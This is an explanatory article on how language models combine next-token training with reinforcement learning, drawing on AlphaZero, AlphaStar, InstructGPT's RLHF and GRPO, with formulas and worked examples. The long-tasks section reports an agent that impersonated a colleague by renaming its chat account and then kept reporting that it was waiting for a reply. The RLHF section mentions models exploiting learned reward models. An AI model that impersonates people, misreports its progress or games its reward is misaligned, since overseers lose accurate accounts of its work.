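# Combining next-token training with reinforcement learning in language models

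## What are the two training methods, and why combine them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn in two main ways. In next-token training, a model is shown text that people wrote and learns to give higher probability to whatever came next. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces something, such as a program or a proof, and training makes that kind of output more or less likely depending on how the result scores. Developers start with next-token training and add RL later. Each method makes up for a weakness of the other, and these weaknesses matter most on long tasks.

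### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed list of tokens. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have 250,624 tokens on their list. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token on its list. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

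In RL, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. In chess, the policy takes the board position as input, and the action is a move. In a language model, the input is the text so far and the action is the next token, although many implementations treat the whole answer as one action (Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. If the model works as an agent, the rollout also includes the commands it issues and the computer's replies. The reward is the attempt's score, often set by an automatic check, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

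### The two objectives

Next-token training minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $D$ is the corpus, $w$ is a text of $T$ tokens from it, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is everything before that token. $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, while one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe pretraining as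 behaviour cloning, the RL term for learning to copy recorded behaviour.

RL maximises the expected reward, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, define as an average over prompts and over the answers that the model samples. Written out, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set, $y$ runs over the possible answers, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. For an agent that acts over many steps, $r$ becomes the sum of the rewards along the way, and often only the last of them is anything but zero.

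To raise $J$, the training software needs its gradient: the direction in which to move $\theta$. The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate a unit test. The way round is that in the sum over answers only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting that turns the sum into an average over prompts $x$ and sampled answers $y$:

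$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some answers and pushes each one up in proportion to its reward $r$. Most later methods descend from it. In practice, people replace $r$ with $r - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. Lambert shows that this makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The difference $r - b$ is one estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected.

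Next-token training and reinforcement learning both move the parameters along the gradient of a log-probability. Next-token training uses text written by people and always gives it a weight of one, while reinforcement learning uses text generated by the model and weights it by the reward.

### A prompt with three answers

Suppose a model can answer the prompt "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" in only three ways, each a single token: 23, 29 or 27. The first two are prime, but 27 is 3 × 9. Suppose also that the training corpus contains many careless answers, and that the model has learned the proportion of each answer exactly: 30% for 23, 10% for 29 and 60% for 27.

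More next-token training on the same corpus now changes nothing on average, because the loss is at its lowest when the model matches the text. Six answers in ten stay wrong. Training on a demonstration, an example in which somebody answers 29, does change the odds, and so does REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a prime and 0 otherwise:

| Answer | Start | After one step on a demonstration of 29 | After one average REINFORCE step |
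|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (prime) | 30.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| 29 (prime) | 10.0% | 30.8% | 11.3% |
| 27 (not prime) | 60.0% | 41.3% | 50.4% |

(Both columns assume a step of size one on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.)

One step of training on the demonstration tripled the probability of 29, a rare answer. It also slightly lowered the probability of 23, which is just as correct, and a demonstration of 27 would have made that wrong answer more likely in the same way. REINFORCE lowered the probability of the wrong answer by almost ten percentage points without needing a correct example. But it barely changed the probability of 29, because the model rarely samples it, and it widened 23's lead over 29 even though both primes earn the same reward.

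### What each method misses

Next-token training gets a signal from every token, and pretraining alone supplied 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. However, the loss does not measure whether the text achieves its purpose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave this as a reason to train on human judgments, noting that maximum likelihood does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless slip. A wrong digit that ruins a calculation can increase the loss exactly as much as an unexpected synonym.

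Reward directly measures what we want from the model, but it is sparse. A rollout of several thousand tokens may receive a single 0 or 1, and REINFORCE applies that number to every token. If every attempt at a prompt fails, the prompt contributes no gradient under REINFORCE, GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a popular successor) or two other methods, according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh studied a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. They tried denser rewards, incentives for diverse answers and finer assignment of credit, but none of these got the model to learn. Adding easier versions of the problem did, with the RL algorithm unchanged.

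How often a model succeeds at least once is therefore worth measuring separately from how often it succeeds. The usual names are pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does (also called coverage). If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p$ = 0.1%, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time, so the model would learn nothing from RL on most visits to the problem. In real evaluations $p$ is unknown, and plugging in an estimate gives a pass@$k$ that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) avoids this by taking $n$ attempts, counting the $c$ that pass, and computing the chance that a random $k$ of them include a pass, $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With one pass in 20 attempts, this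 method gives a pass@10 of 50%, while the plug-in formula gives 40%.

The two methods are usually combined because demonstrations raise the model's success rate above zero, and reinforcement learning can then optimise for success itself. The idea predates large language models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed MIXER, which mixed the next-token loss with REINFORCE. MIXER aimed to optimise the final evaluation metric directly and to correct exposure bias, a mismatch that arises because a model learns to continue human text but, in use, has to continue its own text, including its errors.

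### Why long tasks are hard

In a long-horizon task, success depends on many successive decisions and becomes known only late. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by the number of steps it needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) think no single count is enough, and ask whether the outcome depends on keeping track of state, or on recovering, across repeated interactions.

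The standard worry is that errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error is fatal, then all $N$ steps succeed with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, to about 37% at 100 steps, and to 0.7% at 500. Yann LeCun made a well-known argument against next-token models from this calculation. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates it, if each token has an error probability of $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. Sinha and colleagues stress an encouraging side of the same arithmetic. At 99.9% per step, the chance of success doesn't fall below one half until 693 steps, so a gain that looks negligible on a short test can make tasks ten times as long feasible.

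An agent that can recover from errors is more likely to finish a long task. Suppose the agent still slips on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine slips in ten. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the 500-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. About a tenth of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about six in ten if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but they show that survival can depend heavily on recovery.

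Real agents often fail to recover when they could. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

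A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them on each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, later accuracy dropped further, even in larger models. They attribute this to next-token training, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering kept a steady accuracy even when the whole history was wrong. It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward, because these models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and removing old turns from the history helped the other models too.

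The independent-error formula is a baseline, and how far real agents depart from it is disputed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the data fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and that the length an agent can manage 80% of the time is about a third of the length it manages half the time. METR, the evaluation organisation that collected the data, reports a wider gap, a factor of four to six, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's reading of failed runs also suggested that newer models adapt to mistakes, whereas an older GPT-4 repeated the failing action. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis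 by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Very long tasks would then go better than the independent-error formula predicts.

That conclusion may be premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate never falls within any of them. In Zhao's experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. The task was synthetic, and much of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt, but the result is some evidence against that conclusion.

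### The usual stages

Developers normally train a language model in four stages. Pretraining is next-token training on a very large general corpus, and midtraining continues it on a smaller, curated corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on demonstrations of good answers to prompts. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). Song and colleagues observe that the first three stages share the next-token objective and differ only in their data.

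Midtraining is the least standardised of the four, and it can help prepare a model for long tasks. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, explain that pretraining usually shows a model 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time and almost no records of agents at work. Their midtraining uses stretches of 256,000 tokens, enough for many whole code repositories, and includes a small share of such records. They do this partly to keep SFT short, because very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL.

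The order is a convention, and developers vary it. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RL for reasoning famous, went through SFT, then RL, then SFT and RL again, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then midtrained on about 1.9 trillion. Its developers then used RL to train five specialist copies, merged them into one model, and finished with SFT to fill the remaining gaps.

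Game-playing systems had already combined imitation and reward to learn long chains of decisions. DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaStar learned to play board games and StarCraft II, respectively, at a very high level, even though a game's result comes only after many moves. Can the same methods make language models better at long tasks?

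## How did AlphaZero and AlphaStar learn to play?

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a real-time war game, by copying human players and then competing against a league of other AI players. Both build on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Of the three, AlphaGo's training is the closest to a language model's.

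### AlphaGo: imitation, then reward

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate human players. They used 30 million positions from an online Go server and raised the probability of the move that the human chose in each one. This is next-token training with moves instead of tokens. On new positions, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best system from other groups.

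The researchers then copied the network and improved the copy with REINFORCE. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, applied to every move it had made. Playing without any look-ahead, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the one it started from. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained by imitation alone.

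AlphaGo also needed a value function, a network that estimates from a single position who will win. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results and judged new positions poorly (a squared error of 0.37, against 0.19 on the training games), because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. They solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each, which brought the error to 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on the training positions. The same problem arises in learning from long tasks, because a thousand steps that share one outcome are far less informative than a thousand independent examples.

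In the finished program, a tree search combined these parts. The search worked better when the imitation network suggested the moves than when the stronger RL network did. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The prime-number example showed a small version of this effect.

### How AlphaZero searches

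AlphaGo Zero, the next version, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero generalizes the same algorithm to chess and shogi as well as Go.

AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. Given a position $s$, it produces a probability for each move and a value $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win). Before each move, the program uses this network to run a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. The search consists of many simulations, each with three steps:

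1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each turn until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it once, to get its move probabilities and its value.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. (The sign of the value flips from one player's turn to the next.)

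The score in the first step is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after playing move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave that move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum counts visits to all the moves in that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. Early on, the network's probabilities largely decide where the search goes. Later, the average values do.

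### A search by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. We set $c$ to 1 and start both average values at zero. The last column below gives the network's value for the new position that each simulation reaches, from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value found |
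|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A (tie, higher probability) | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.56 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | B | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | B | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.55 | B | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.53 | B | +0.4 |

In simulation 4, for instance, A has two visits and an average value of −0.1, so its score is −0.1 + 0.7 × √3 / 3 = 0.30. B has one visit and a value of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 0.3 × √3 / 2 = 0.56.

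The search ends with two visits to A and six to B. The network gave A a probability of 70% and B 30%, but A received 25% of the visits and B 75%. The shift came from the second simulation, which went one move further along A and reached a bad position. A ninth simulation would return to A, because A's bonus has grown with each visit to B.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and then picked a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. In matches it played the most visited move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the search averages the network's values over a large part of the tree, so errors in those values tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead use the best reply at every level, which can carry the largest error up to the final decision.

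### Training the network on its own search

After each self-play game, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets. The visit shares from the search, $\pi$, are the target for the network's move probabilities $p$. The result of the game, $z$, is the target for its value $v$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training minimises

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

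The last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, discourages large parameters. In the example above, the targets are 25% for A and 75% for B. The middle term starts at 0.99 and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities match the targets. If the network valued the position at +0.1 and the player won, the first term would be 0.81.

The middle term does not contain $z$, so training would have made B more likely even if the player had lost this game. The result affects the move probabilities only indirectly, by improving the value estimates that guide later searches. REINFORCE, by contrast, would have made every move of the lost game less likely, including the good ones.

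AlphaZero combines supervised fitting with reward, although people usually describe it as pure reinforcement learning. All its data comes from self-play, but it fits its policy by cross-entropy, the same loss as next-token training. Its targets are the search's move probabilities, $\pi$, instead of the word a person wrote. Silver and colleagues trained a comparison network for AlphaGo Zero with the same formula, setting $\pi$ to 1 for the move a human had played and giving the value term less weight. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-play network (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

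The improved network then guides the next round of games, which makes the search stronger and its results better training targets. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that in the final evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

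DeepMind used the same method to train AlphaZero for every game, but trained a separate network for each one. Even so, *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong.

### Expert iteration and MuZero

AlphaZero belongs to a family of methods known as expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. A slow "expert", usually a search, makes better decisions than a fast "apprentice", usually a network. The apprentice learns to copy the expert, and the expert then uses the improved apprentice to search better. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, write the apprentice's loss in round $k$ as

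$$\mathcal{L}_k(\phi) = \sum_{s}\Big[\ell_\pi\big(F^\pi_\phi(s),\,\pi^E_k(s)\big) + \lambda_v\,\ell_v\big(F^v_\phi(s),\,\hat v_k(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ runs over the positions the expert searched. $F^\pi_\phi$ and $F^v_\phi$ are the apprentice's move probabilities and value, $\pi^E_k$ is the expert's choice of moves, and $\hat v_k$ is the value target. The functions $\ell_\pi$ and $\ell_v$ measure how far the apprentice's move probabilities and value are from these targets, and $\lambda_v$ weights the value loss. AlphaZero uses MCTS as the expert, cross-entropy for $\ell_\pi$, and squared error for $\ell_v$, with the game's result as the value target. If $\lambda_v$ is zero, the apprentice learns only to choose moves.

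The loop makes progress only while the expert is better than the apprentice. In AlphaZero, the expert's advantage comes from extra computation and from exact rules, which make it possible to compute where a line of play leads. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learns its own model of how the game responds to moves and searches using that model. It no longer needs the rules to look ahead, but it still needs real games to train the model. DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero approach to formal mathematics.

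### AlphaStar: imitation in a game too complex to search

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army, all at once and without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. A game involves thousands of actions over about ten minutes, with around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), used no search, partly to avoid depending on an imperfect model of the game. Its network outputs each action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Each part depends on the ones before it, much as each token in a text depends on earlier tokens.

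AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players, which raised its win rate against the toughest built-in opponent tested from 87% to 96%. This second stage resembles SFT after pretraining in language models. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players.

The RL stage rewarded AlphaStar with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward gives little help in finding new strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so RL pushes it back to ground units long before it could learn to use aircraft well. Trying random actions is also very unlikely to produce a competent air attack, because the game takes thousands of actions.

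AlphaStar used human data in two further ways to get past this problem. Throughout RL, training included a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation network. This kept the agent from abandoning human styles of play. The researchers also took the build order from a human game (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and gave the agent extra reward for following it. The reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human's. A similar reward compared the sets of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in the game. Each type of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time.

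### The league of opponents

Self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league in which they regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as permanent opponents, nearly 900 of them over 44 days.

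The main agents, which DeepMind intended to be strong all-round players, spent about half their games on these past players. An agent met each past player with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against that opponent and $p$ controls how strongly the selection favours hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that wins half its games against the agent appears 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth. Other agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses. Some trained only to beat the main agents and others to find strategies that no agent in the league could counter, and the main agents then had to learn to defend against what the exploiters found.

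In smaller experiments on one map, agents trained by pure self-play reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1,519. Mixing in past opponents raised the rating only to 1,540, but increased the agent's worst win rate against its own earlier versions from 46% to 71%. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

The final version of AlphaStar played all three of the game's races at Grandmaster level, the top league on the official online ladder, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind entered it anonymously and limited how fast it could act. The test did not measure whether a person who played it repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

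The experiments that removed human data were also on one map, with a limited training budget:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders and the reward for following them | 1,540 |

On this scale, an opponent that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, so RL from scratch produced an agent weaker than the very easy one. Starting from imitation and then applying RL gained only 84 points over imitation alone, while adding a KL penalty to keep the agent close to human play throughout training gained another 380. A much longer run might have narrowed these gaps, and results from one map don't show how large they would be in the full game.

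Human data mattered much less in Go. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used handcrafted inputs. AlphaGo Zero, which used neither, beat it 89 games to 11. The result shows that Go programs did not need human examples, although the match was not a controlled comparison.

### Where the strength came from

AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, and this was also AlphaStar's main reward. AlphaStar's extra rewards came from human games and encouraged the agent to try certain openings, but they did not indicate which openings were good. Both systems became strong through training on this simple reward, not through clever reward design.

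Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at Go. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when its network alone played the move it gave the highest probability. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. The gap understates search's contribution, because the network had learned to choose moves entirely from earlier searches.

AlphaStar relied more on its value function. During training only, the researchers also gave the value function information about the opponent's side of the game. This made its predictions less noisy, which gave a clearer signal about which actions had helped. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82% of its games when trained with this information and 22% when trained without it. The finished agent didn't need the value function to play.

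Strong play without search is also possible in Go, though so far at a lower level. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained the program QZero for five months on seven graphics cards, without human games or search. Its network estimates the eventual reward for every possible move, and QZero tends to choose moves with higher estimates. Training normally corrects each estimate using the estimates for the next position. Those are random at the start, and in three attempts the network ended up giving identical outputs. When Liu and Wang instead began by training it on the final results of games, it started to learn in all three attempts.

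QZero reached an estimated rating of 2,000 to 2,100. AlphaGo's network rates about 2,200 when it plays without search, and this is the version Liu and Wang mean when they call QZero comparable to AlphaGo. Top professionals rate around 3,600 to 3,800. QZero also didn't learn purely from wins and losses, because its reward included a bonus for the margin of victory. But it was still improving when the experiment ended, and its hardware was tiny compared with AlphaZero's. The result suggests that search is a very effective way to learn Go, but not the only one.

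### What games supply

AlphaZero could learn from so little because board games, unlike most tasks, have exact rules. Its search uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game is over and to score it. It can also try a disastrous move thousands of times in simulation without consequence. StarCraft's rules are just as exact, but hidden information makes looking ahead much harder.

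The outcome of a game is also easy to determine with certainty. A few lines of code can decide who won at Go, and no player can win by persuading the scorer. Some language-model tasks come close to this, such as proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score a business plan.

Go also has at most 362 possible moves per turn, including passing, and AlphaGo Zero capped its games at 722 turns. A language model chooses from far more options at every step, and an agent's task may have no natural end. AlphaStar shows that learning can still work with a huge number of possible actions, but it had nearly a million human games to imitate.

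Finally, in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Two equal players each win about half their games of Go, even if both play at random. The reward therefore carries some information from the first game, unlike the reward for a fixed problem that a language model always fails. Self-play alone was not enough in StarCraft, where beating an equally weak opponent taught the agent little about good strategy. But having an evenly matched opponent explains how AlphaZero could start from random moves, and why researchers have tried to have language models write their own training problems.

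## How is a reward signal added to a language model?

No simple program can tell a good summary from a bad one, so developers who wanted to reward good writing had to build a scorer. They asked people to compare answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. For mathematics and code, they later used automatic checks.

### Learning a reward from human preferences

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers ran SFT on them. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the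 researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Third, the researchers used RL to raise the SFT model's scores from the reward model, on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

The reward model is a language model that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. When people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

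The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training raises the probability of the choice people made, just as next-token training raises the probability of the word people wrote.

The resulting reward is far from exact. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted the preferences of contractors outside its training data 69.6% of the time.

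### PPO and the KL penalty

InstructGPT's RL stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE. Generating answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the current model. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model generated it. It then maximises

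$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, which PPO computes with the help of a value function, and clip keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%. This stops one batch from changing the model too much.

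Many small changes can still add up. Over a long run, the model could drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, as DeepMind did to keep AlphaStar close to human play. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model loses $0.69\beta$ from its reward.

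This objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi_\theta$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest when the two are equal.

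Suppose the reference model answers the earlier prompt, "Name a prime number between 20 and 30", with the same probabilities as before, and each prime again earns a reward of 1:

| Answer | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (prime) | 30.0% | 48.3% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 29 (prime) | 10.0% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| 27 (not prime) | 60.0% | 35.6% | 16.9% | less than 0.01% |

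At every setting, 23 stays three times as likely as 29 because both earn the same reward. Without the penalty, any mixture of the two primes would be optimal, including one that never gives 29. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that answers with equal rewards also keep their relative probabilities if the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction.

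The formula also shows how much this kind of RL depends on next-token training. An answer that the reference model could never produce still has zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to the highest-reward answers it can produce.

### InstructGPT's next-token term

RLHF made InstructGPT better at following instructions but worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues added a further term to the RL objective:

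$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D}\left[\log\pi_\theta(w)\right]$$

This term is the next-token objective on text $w$ from the pretraining corpus $D$, weighted by $\gamma$. Each update pushed the model towards higher rewards and towards predicting ordinary text. MIXER had combined the two kinds of loss seven years earlier, but InstructGPT did so in a general-purpose assistant.

The added term greatly reduced the drops in performance on the standard tests and barely changed how much people liked the answers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT alone beat GPT-3 and accounted for much of this improvement, and RL added to it.

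### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a rule that compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. For programming problems, software runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long reinforcement learning runs. Automatic checks only work when answers can be marked reliably, which is why DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs.

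DeepSeek's RL method, GRPO, also does without PPO's value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

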